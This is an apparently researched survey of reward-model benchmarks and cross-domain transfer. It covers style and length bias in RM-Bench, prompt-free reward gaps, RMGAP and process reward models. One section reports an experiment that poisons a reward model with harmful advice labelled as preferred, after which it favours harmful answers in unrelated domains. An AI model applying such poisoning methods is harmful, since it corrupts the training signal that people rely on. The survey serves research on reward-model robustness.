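*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies style and correctness separately. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help identify the correct one. In chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a good answer, and people checked the result. In mathematics and coding, they sampled many solutions and used answer keys or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. Safety is a partial exception, because an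 uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote the responses, so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing three versions of the correct response with three of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three conditions:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
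- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

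A reward model that always favoured the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs. One that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The table gives percentage scores collected in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. The first three models are scalar models from 2024 or earlier, and the last two are newer generative models.

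| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 57.0 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 75.3 | 93.9 |
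| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 92.7 |

Liu and colleagues found mathematics and code the hardest domains, with the best models of 2024 scoring not far above chance. Mathematics is now the strongest domain for BR-RM-Qwen-8B, while chat has improved much less. The model's easy-to-hard gap is still 15.6 points, compared with 42.4 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

A reward model can have a smaller accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons and still be just as influenced by style. If it judges content well, its scores for better and worse responses are further apart, so the same style effect reverses fewer of its preferences. Assuming score differences are normally distributed, style shifts them by about 0.36 standard deviations for Nemotron and 0.34 for BR-RM, even though Nemotron's easy-to-hard gap is larger, at 24.9 points. This estimate is rough because the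 accuracies pool four domains, but it suggests that much of BR-RM's advantage over Nemotron comes from better judgement of content.

Hard accuracy can also mislead when read alone. The highest in the original results, 69.6%, is from a Tulu 2.5 policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs so that its own probabilities can serve as scores. This policy's accuracy is only 53.6% on easy pairs and 63.0% on normal pairs, so it gains on hard pairs by favouring plain answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for bias with the hard condition and with pairs in which people voted for the shorter response over one at least 1.3 times as long. A rule that always picked the shorter response would get all the voted pairs right.

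Wang and colleagues show why all three conditions are needed. They reweighted the training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, aiming to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs and rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard ones. On normal pairs it fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%, and the overall average barely changed. The model relied less on style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

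### A cue that reverses between subtasks

The results by domain in Liu and colleagues' appendix show that the same reward model can favour elaborate answers in chat and plain ones in mathematics.

| Reward model | Chat: easy | Chat: normal | Chat: hard | Maths: easy | Maths: normal | Maths: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
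| internlm2-20b-reward | 92.4 | 73.4 | 23.7 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Nectar | 74.5 | 48.1 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 |

The Tulu model is the clearest example. Its normal accuracy is just under 50% in both domains, so it shows no ability to judge the content of either. Yet it scores 74.5% on chat pairs where the correct answer is more elaborate, and 63.6% on mathematics pairs where the correct answer is plainer. A benchmark containing only those two kinds of pair would make it look moderately skilled in both domains.

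Part of the contrast between domains comes from the test. The elaborate version of a correct chat answer averages 423 tokens and the short one 40, while in mathematics the averages are 720 and 319. Style therefore varies less in mathematics, which could explain why internlm2-20b-reward's scores are so even there, but not a reversal as large as the Tulu model's. The preference data may have favoured fuller answers to general questions and tidier solutions to mathematics problems, but Liu and colleagues did not trace the cause.

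A reversal can occur within one domain. Another Tulu 2.5 model, trained on a mixture of preference datasets, has an average safety score of 74.9%, but its accuracy varies with which response is more elaborate. It scores 93.9% when a short refusal of a harmful request is paired with an elaborate harmful reply, and 32.2% when the refusal is elaborate and the harmful reply is short. On harmless requests that only sound alarming, where the right response is to answer, it is slightly more accurate when the correct response is the elaborate one.

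### The prompt-free reward gap

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, propose a measure that doesn't require researchers to name a cue, such as length or formatting, in advance. They replaced the prompts in the training pairs of a reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, with other prompts from the same dataset. The score gaps between the responses stayed centred on their original values, so most of each gap did not depend on the question.

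They split the score gap $\Delta r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)$$

The prompt-free gap, $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$, measures which response the model would favour if the prompt were unknown. It is the number that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no preference on average over the prompts that could have produced the two responses:

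$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose $y_1$ explains vaccines in 400 words and $y_2$ does so in two sentences. Of three equally likely prompts, one asks for detail, one sets no length and one asks for two sentences. If $y_1$ outscores $y_2$ by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on these prompts, in that order, the prompt-free gap is 1.0, and $y_1$ scores higher even when the user asked for two sentences. If the gaps are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, the prompt-free gap is zero and the preference depends entirely on the request.

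A simple average would give the same answers here, but a few extreme gaps can badly distort it. Mao and colleagues imagine a model that scores $y_1$ a million points higher on 0.1% of prompts and one point lower on all the others. The average gap is about +999, although the model scores $y_2$ higher on almost every prompt. The logistic function $\sigma$ limits the influence of extreme gaps, so the formula gives about −1. The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. Mao and colleagues estimate the average by sampling prompts from the dataset and weighting each by how likely it is to produce the two responses.

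Their training method sorts the pairs in each batch into a low group and a high group by their prompt-free gap. It updates the reward model only on the low group, which includes pairs where the model's prompt-free preference favours the rejected response. Pairs in the high group return to the pool and can be considered again a limited number of times. The reasoning is that the model already ranks these pairs correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on them would reinforce its reliance on those reasons.

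Mao and colleagues first tried the new method on Reddit preferences, selected so that the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. With a 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%. In another test, they copied half of the pairs, added an instruction to each copy to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and reversed the label to match. Ordinary training on the enlarged set gave 46.4%, down from 52.0% on the original pairs alone. The new method gave 51.6%, preventing nearly all of that drop.

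On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised the RewardBench average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for a rival method that adds constructed pairs. The model's reasoning score rose from 78% to 89%. In best-of-N sampling with 32 samples and reward models trained on the Reddit data, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 45.1% to 48.3%, and the length-adjusted win rate from 35.8% to 44.7%. The gain was larger after the adjustment, as one would expect if the reward model relied less on length.

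RewardBench is an awkward test of reasoning for this purpose because its mathematics pairs contain the format flaw. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, but some faults are visible in the response alone. A solution that claims 7 × 8 = 54 contains an error whatever the question was. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to both responses, as with two solutions to the same unusual problem, the prompt-free gap equals the entire gap, even for a reward model that checks every step. The prompt-free gap is therefore better suited to chat, where many prompts could lead to similar answers, than to mathematics or code.

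### RMGAP: when style is the right answer

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models judge style, which RM-Bench treats as a distraction. The benchmark, from May 2026, has 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses to one task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a new prompt that this response suits best of the four, and then two paraphrases of the prompt.

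One item asks for a definition of armed robbery in two prompts, one from someone preparing legal documents and the other from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to choose the terse, formal response for the first prompt and the long, chatty one for the second.

With this design, a reward model cannot succeed through surface features alone. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. For any two of them, it would be right under one response's prompt and wrong under the other's, so its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%. It would also pick the best of four exactly 25% of the time.

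Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of scalar models, generative scorers and DPO policies. The table gives pairwise accuracy for five of them, with best-of-N accuracy over four responses in the last column.

| Scorer | Reasoning | Writing | Chat | Safety | Average | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 65.85 | 67.69 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 70.60 | 65.60 | 72.19 | 70.67 | 69.77 | 49.27 |
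| Qwen2.5-7B, asked whether each response is good | 65.69 | 62.40 | 70.86 | 67.88 | 66.81 | 43.82 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (scalar) | 59.23 | 62.43 | 65.13 | 63.93 | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 54.06 | 56.04 | 56.42 | 55.01 | 55.38 | 31.07 |

The best pairwise accuracy is 69.97% and the best best-of-N accuracy is 49.27%, nearly twice the chance level. The leading models use the prompt but often give its requirements too little weight. Some of the lowest scores occur because models grade responses from 1 to 10 and ties count as errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.00% with this method, far below chance.

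Zhou and Li conclude that reasoning is hard for every type of model. It is the weakest domain for most of the scalar models and both DPO policies, but the two Qwen scorers in the table do worse on writing than on reasoning. Qwen3-235B is about as accurate on reasoning as on safety.

The reasoning result also means something different from a low mathematics score on RM-Bench. Zhou and Li checked final answers in mathematics and ran code against tests, so all the responses being compared are correct, and a low score can't come from a reward model missing an error. They suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences of style, which makes the better match harder to find.

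RMGAP therefore measures sensitivity to stylistic preferences more than the capability each domain is named after. This sensitivity is also a skill, because the prompts describe a situation without naming the style, and the reward model has to infer that a legal document calls for formal wording. But a model could do this perfectly and still be unable to tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

The labels are also less certain than labels from a unit test. Language models wrote the responses and the prompts, and other language models checked that they matched. The filter required an average rating of at least 7 out of 10 across an item's four prompts, so an item rated 9, 9, 9 and 3 would pass even though one prompt fits its response poorly. Zhou and Li inspected 20% of the items by hand, but they don't report how often people chose the intended response, so it is unclear how far 69.97% is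 from the highest achievable accuracy.

RM-Bench and RMGAP can also encourage developers to treat length in opposite ways. A reward model that ignored length completely would avoid one of the main traps in RM-Bench's hard pairs, but would lose a useful signal when an RMGAP prompt calls for a terse answer. Combining the two designs would show whether a model can handle both demands. For a prompt that asks for a two-line proof, the responses could be a valid short proof, a valid long one, an invalid short one and an invalid long one. A good reward model would rank the valid short proof first and the valid long proof above the invalid short one.

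## Training in one domain and testing in another

A transfer experiment keeps the starting model fixed and changes only the training pairs. Few published studies do this with reward models, and in those that do, "domain" can mean a school subject, a language, a dataset or a kind of advice.

### The design of a transfer experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether training on code pairs helps a reward model judge mathematics. They train a model on code pairs only and measure its accuracy on mathematics pairs. To interpret the result, they need the model's accuracy on the same mathematics pairs before the code training, since it may have judged mathematics well already. They also need a ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same starting model after training on mathematics pairs. The share of the gap recovered is

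$$R = \frac{A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{source}}$ is the accuracy after training on the source domain (code), and $A_{\text{target}}$ is the accuracy after training on the target domain (mathematics). The test pairs for all three accuracies come from the target domain.

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on English answers from three Reddit forums and tested them on answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. When prompted to compare two answers, the base language model chose the preferred one 56.1% of the time on average. The English-trained reward model scored 62.0%, and one trained on translated pairs scored 65.9%. English training therefore closed $5.9/9.8 \approx 60\%$ of the gap between the base model and the reward model trained on translated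 pairs.

That share depends on the baseline. A new scalar reward model has no meaningful accuracy before training, because its final layer starts with random weights. Wu and Choudhury's baseline is a prompted language model, which is a different kind of scorer. With random guessing as the baseline, English training would recover $12.0/15.9 \approx 75\%$ of the gap. Researchers can avoid the problem by further training an existing reward model, although that model has usually been trained on many domains already.

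A good experiment also has a control model trained on the same number of preference pairs from a different source. Without one, a gain in mathematics after training on code could have come from any additional training.

### Training on code alone

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a reward model on code and found that it also improved in chat and mathematics. They collected solutions to programming problems from a policy during reinforcement learning and formed 52,574 pairs, each with a chosen solution that passed every test and a rejected solution that failed at least one. They then added pairs, about 30%, in which the rejected solution was written for a different problem.

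Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favour correctness over style. The appendix shows that they trained CodeScaler from this same Skywork model, so CodeScaler's high scores in chat and safety are mostly retained from Skywork's earlier training. The differences between the two models' scores measure what the code training changed. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller sizes, again starting from the Skywork model of that size.

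| Size | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| 4B | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
| 8B | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

Chat and mathematics scores improved at every model size, so the gains are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Zhu and colleagues did not train the same models on chat or mathematics pairs, so the gains cannot be compared with those from in-domain training, but the share of errors removed gives some idea of their size. At 8B, code training removed 20% of the errors in mathematics, 12% in chat and 13% in code. Safety scores barely changed. The 8B model had little room to improve, but the 1.7B model could have gained 7.1 points and gained only 0.2.

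Mathematics gained more than code at all three sizes, which is odd. If the training had taught the model to check code and some of that skill had carried over, code should have gained the most. The training may have weakened the model's preference for elaborate answers. Headings and extra explanation don't help an answer pass a unit test, so the code labels may have counteracted a preference learned from earlier data.

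The results by difficulty partly support this. The 1.7B model gained 7.0 points on hard pairs, where the incorrect response is the more elaborate one, but only 0.9 on normal pairs, where the styles match, and it lost 1.1 on easy pairs. If score differences are normally distributed, the influence of style fell from about 0.67 to 0.55 standard deviations for the 1.7B model. For the 8B model, it fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, but accuracy on normal pairs rose by 2.4 points, so the larger model seems to have also become better at judging content. Some preference for length remained even in code, where incorrect top-scoring solutions had code that was on average 28% longer than that of correct ones.

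Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement outside code. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't train a control on an equal number of pairs from another domain. The mismatched pairs may also have contributed to the improvement, since they teach the model to check whether an answer fits its prompt. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of these pairs but report the effect only on code. They also didn't test transfer from chat to code. The direction may matter, because *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that, in policies, transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks is asymmetric.

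### A preference that spreads across topics

Transfer can also make a reward model worse. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful response was labelled "chosen". They tested it on advice in seven other domains, such as law, sports and home repairs. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so the reward model could not succeed by recognising one writer's style.

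They also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled "chosen". The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

| Test pairs | Before training | Politeness control | Harmful medical advice | Harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in domains absent from training | 0% | 7.7% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
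| Broad open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The preference for harm spread almost completely from one kind of advice to others, but much less to broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On RewardBench 2, the safety score fell by only 11.0 points after the medical training and 6.6 after the financial training. That part of the benchmark mostly tests whether the model can judge when a response should comply or refuse, rather than whether it can distinguish sound advice from harmful advice. Transfer in this experiment therefore seems to depend more on a shared type of judgement than on a shared topic. Medicine and home repairs are unrelated topics, but both required the model to rank a harmful answer against a sound one.

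The speed of the change suggests that the model did not have to learn a new skill. Before the training, it ranked sound advice above harmful advice in every test pair, so it could already tell them apart, and the training reversed which one scored higher. The model's internal vectors for harmful responses moved closer to the direction that the final layer scores highly, which did not happen in the control. Learning a new skill, such as finding a bug in unfamiliar code, may need far more data.

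Narrow training also had side effects unrelated to harm. The control's average score gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37.1 to 3.0, even though its training pairs contained no harmful responses. On RewardBench 2, both harmful versions lost the most in precise instruction following, where they dropped 11.9 and 9.7 points. Puri and Prakash's main RewardBench 2 results leave out the control, so this loss could come from either the harmful labels or training on 1,000 pairs of one kind.

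### From one preference dataset to another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer among three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Its domains are collections of preferences, not capabilities such as coding or tool use. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each trained with the original labels of one helpfulness dataset.

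| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Training on a different dataset lowers scores by 3.8 to 11.7 points, even though all three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness. The datasets differ in several ways. The chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their experiment which difference matters most.

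They mainly studied what happens when the labels come from a weaker model, which imitates people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset's training pairs and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, only on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the original labels.

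On HelpSteer3, a 1B Llama teacher scored 74.03%, the 8B student 75.74%, and an 8B model trained on the original labels 79.34%. The student recovered $1.71/5.31 \approx 32\%$ of the gap between the teacher and the model trained on original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, which neither the teacher nor the student had trained on, the same teacher scored 52.96% and the same student 54.42%, while an 8B model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 72.64%. The student recovered only 7% of that gap.

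Across all six datasets and two model families, students trained this way were 1.0 point below the model with original labels on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on unseen ones. Most of the loss on unseen datasets comes from changing datasets. Le and colleagues show that models trained on the source dataset's original labels still fall 5.2 points short there, so the weak teacher's labels add only about 1.2 points.

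Le and colleagues also propose a training method called ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal vectors move away from those of the original language model, on the theory that training on one dataset overwrites features useful for others. ANCHOR cut the extra loss from weak labels to 0.2 points, and its average accuracy on the source datasets slightly exceeded that of models trained on original labels. Its total shortfall on unseen datasets was still 5.5 points. A Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

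The 5.2-point figure probably understates how much performance drops when the dataset changes, because one of the ceilings is too low. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, scored 89.3% on it, while those trained on the other two harmlessness datasets, Anthropic Harmless and RAIL, scored 92.6% and 96.5%. The Qwen results follow the same pattern. These cases count as negative losses in the average, and without PKU-SafeRLHF as a target, the average loss is 7.4 points.

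The PKU-SafeRLHF results also show how the share of the gap recovered can become meaningless. The Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the larger model trained on the original labels scored 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. A student trained with an extra term that rewards confident predictions beat the teacher by 1.23 points, or 1,538% of the gap. Papers should report the points gained alongside the share, especially when the gap is small.

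### Using unlabelled examples from the target domain

Responses in a new domain are often much easier to collect than preferences between them. Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, trains a reward model on labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled responses from the target domain. It is designed to give the two domains similar internal vectors, so that a final layer trained on source preferences also works on the target.

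DIAL adds a second output, called the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to give high numbers to source responses and low numbers to target responses. A penalty limits how sharply its output can change between similar vectors. Under that limit, the largest difference the critic can achieve between the two averages approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. The language model underneath is then trained to shrink this distance while the reward layer learns the source preferences:

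$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta,\phi) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual pairwise loss on the source pairs, $d$ is the critic's output, and $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the language model, the reward layer and the critic. The formula leaves out the penalty on the critic.

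Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of shift, using reward models built on Gemma 2B:

- **Language:** English pairs as the source and Korean, Thai or Chinese versions as the target.
- **Noise:** Reddit posts that a language model had rewritten formally as the source, and the original posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes, as the target.
- **Few labels:** ten labelled safety pairs as the source and 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset as the target.
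- **Complexity:** fragments of student arguments of about 10 to 100 words as the source, and full essays of about 200 to 600 words as the target.

The table averages their results over forums, languages and data splits. The last column gives the share of the gap between source-only and target training that DIAL recovered. The complexity results are rank correlations with human scores, not accuracies.

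| Shift | Source pairs only | DIAL | Trained on target labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 62.0% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 106% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 59% |
| Few labels | 84.3% | 92.0% | 100% | 49% |
| Complexity | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

DIAL recovered the whole gap when only the language changed. The translated answers had the same content and labels as the originals, so the preferences were the same. DIAL recovered the least when the reward model had to move from short fragments to whole essays, where a grader must also consider how the parts of an argument fit together. A simpler method did slightly better on that test, with a rank correlation of 0.562. It used no target examples and added ordinary text-prediction training on the chosen source responses. The few-label test is useful in practice, but it doesn't involve a new domain.

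Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_{\text{source}}, \mu_{\text{target}})$$

$K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains. As stated, the bound uses the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses, which training can't change. DIAL instead reduces the distance between the model's internal vectors for the two domains. The bound supports the method only if those vectors keep the information that determines which response is better.

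Matching the domains doesn't guarantee this, because the critic never uses preference labels. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the model must pick the odd one out. If the source examples contain several fruits and one vegetable, the model can learn the rule "not fruit". If the target examples contain several vegetables and one fruit, that rule wrongly picks a vegetable. Both domains contain fruit and vegetables, so the critic may detect little difference between them and leave the rule in place. In their experiments with five food categories, however, DIAL learned the intended rule, while source-only training often did no better than chance.

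### Mathematics to law, and mathematics to code

Most of the step labels used to train process reward models come from mathematics. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how far the ability to check whether one step follows from another transfers to other domains.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics-trained process reward models on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a college-level test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. The baseline was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The alternative weighted each solution's vote by the reward model's score for its weakest step. If three solutions give answer A with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give answer B with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, B wins by 1.7 to 0.7, whereas A would win a majority vote.

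| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |

Each subject has at most 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.67 points. The Qwen model's gains in law, philosophy and history amount to less than one question each. Its gain in mathematics is about seven questions, and the gains in physics and chemistry are in between.

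Zeng and colleagues then took a mathematics-trained process reward model and trained it further on solutions from all 14 subjects, with step labels from Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting model, VersaPRM, beat majority voting by 7.9% in law, while the Qwen model beat it by 1.3%. To test whether VersaPRM had only become familiar with the question format, they trained two more versions on equal amounts of data, one on mathematics questions only and one on a random mix of subjects. Both sets used the same format, but the mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

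VersaPRM's developers also trained a second version from plain Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, skipping the earlier mathematics training. It was worse at mathematics but about equally good in the other subjects, so the earlier training added little outside mathematics once the model had step labels from those subjects.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much better transfer. They trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and used each to choose among sampled programs. The table shows their results averaged over four coding benchmarks. The two Qwen2.5-Coder policies sampled eight programs per problem and QwQ sampled four.

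| Policy | One sample | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics-trained model did better in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the code-trained model did better in two, and they tied in two. Using a measure based on gradients, Chen and colleagues also found that the mathematics and code answers the reward models chose were slightly more similar to each other than unselected answers were. They think this suggests that the models favour certain reasoning patterns in both domains, though correct answers might be more similar to each other anyway.

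Both sets of results can be true. Mathematics and programming share many kinds of error, such as miscalculated values and missed cases. A legal argument can be logical and still be wrong because it relies on a rule that doesn't apply, and training on algebra gives a reward model no examples of that error. The gains in physics and chemistry fit this explanation, since many problems in those subjects are mainly calculation.

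The base model probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues found that a version of VersaPRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than the Llama version even after training on all 14 subjects, which they attribute to the base model's limited general knowledge. Chen and colleagues started from a general model with 72 billion parameters, which may have learned a great deal about code before any reward training. They did not test that model as a judge without the reward training, so it is unclear how much of its skill came from the mathematics labels.

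Matching a code-trained model is also impressive only if that model is good. Chen and colleagues filtered their main mathematics data by keeping only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error, but they say only that a language model produced the code labels. If the code labels were noisier, the code-trained model would be a weak comparison. With QwQ as the policy, the code-trained model beat majority voting by less than one point on average.

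In an earlier experiment, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on chat, mathematics and code, but added step labels only for mathematics. These labels consistently helped the models choose among 64 solutions to mathematics problems. On code, they helped a 9-billion-parameter reward model but not a 32-billion-parameter one, while on graduate-level science questions they helped only the larger one. The mathematics and code results of Chen and colleagues may therefore come more from their base model, or from the mathematics problems themselves, than from step labels.

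Step labels may not be the best way to cover many domains. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared, across 14 domains, models that score each step with models that judge only the final outcome. Among models that output only scores, the two approaches performed about equally well. Generative models that judged the outcome were the most robust overall and improved results in every domain. *ContextPRM* (2025) still judges each step, but trains the model to assess whether the step is coherent with its context instead of whether it is correct in isolation. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics, as one would expect if coherence transfers more easily than subject knowledge. However, a coherent step can still be incorrect, for example when a legal argument cites the wrong rule.

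### Training on two skills and testing their combination

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, trains a reward model on two single capabilities, such as coding and tool use, and then tests it on prompts that need both, like those in CrossEval's combined subtasks.

The closest experiments use models that write answers rather than reward models. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two language models on examples that combined up to three skills and tested them on combinations of up to five. Some of the tested skills had appeared in training only on their own. The paper concludes that models can learn to combine skills from examples, but the training data included combinations of other skills, so the experiment didn't test training on single skills alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning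 Post-Training* found only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills. For example, training models to build binary search trees, which sort items along one dimension, did not transfer strongly to building k-d trees, which divide a two-dimensional space.

The same experiment with a reward model would need three versions of one starting model: one trained on separate coding and tool-use pairs, one trained on an equal number of pairs that combine the two skills, and one with no further training. The share of the gap recovered would be the first version's gain over the third on the combined test, divided by the second version's gain over the third. Researchers would also have to report accuracy on coding and tool use separately, to distinguish a failure to combine the skills from a failure at one of them.

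## Judging code and tool use, where the text alone may not settle the matter

Reward models have difficulty judging code and tool use because the text alone may not show whether a response works. A reader can find an algebra mistake on the page, but often has to click a web page's button to learn whether it works. When a reward model ranks two code or tool-use responses wrongly, its input may have lacked the information needed to decide, or the model may have had that information but been unable to use it.

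*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of missing evidence. One is the state of the environment, such as a changed file or a live web page, which the text may not record. The other is a fact the judge does not know, such as the current guidance on a drug's dosage.

### What a reward model needs to see

| Evidence | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The available tools and their descriptions | A call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a claim that no suitable tool is available |
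| The arguments of each call | A search for the wrong date |
| The results returned | An answer that contradicts the tool's output |
| The code's behaviour when run | A crash, or a button that does nothing |

For example, suppose a user asks how many red items a warehouse has in stock today. One response gives the total as 200 and the other as 170, in otherwise identical wording. A reward model given only the prompt and responses has no basis for choosing between them. The inventory tool returned 50 red T-shirts, 120 red mugs and 30 red hats, so the first response is right and the second left out the hats.

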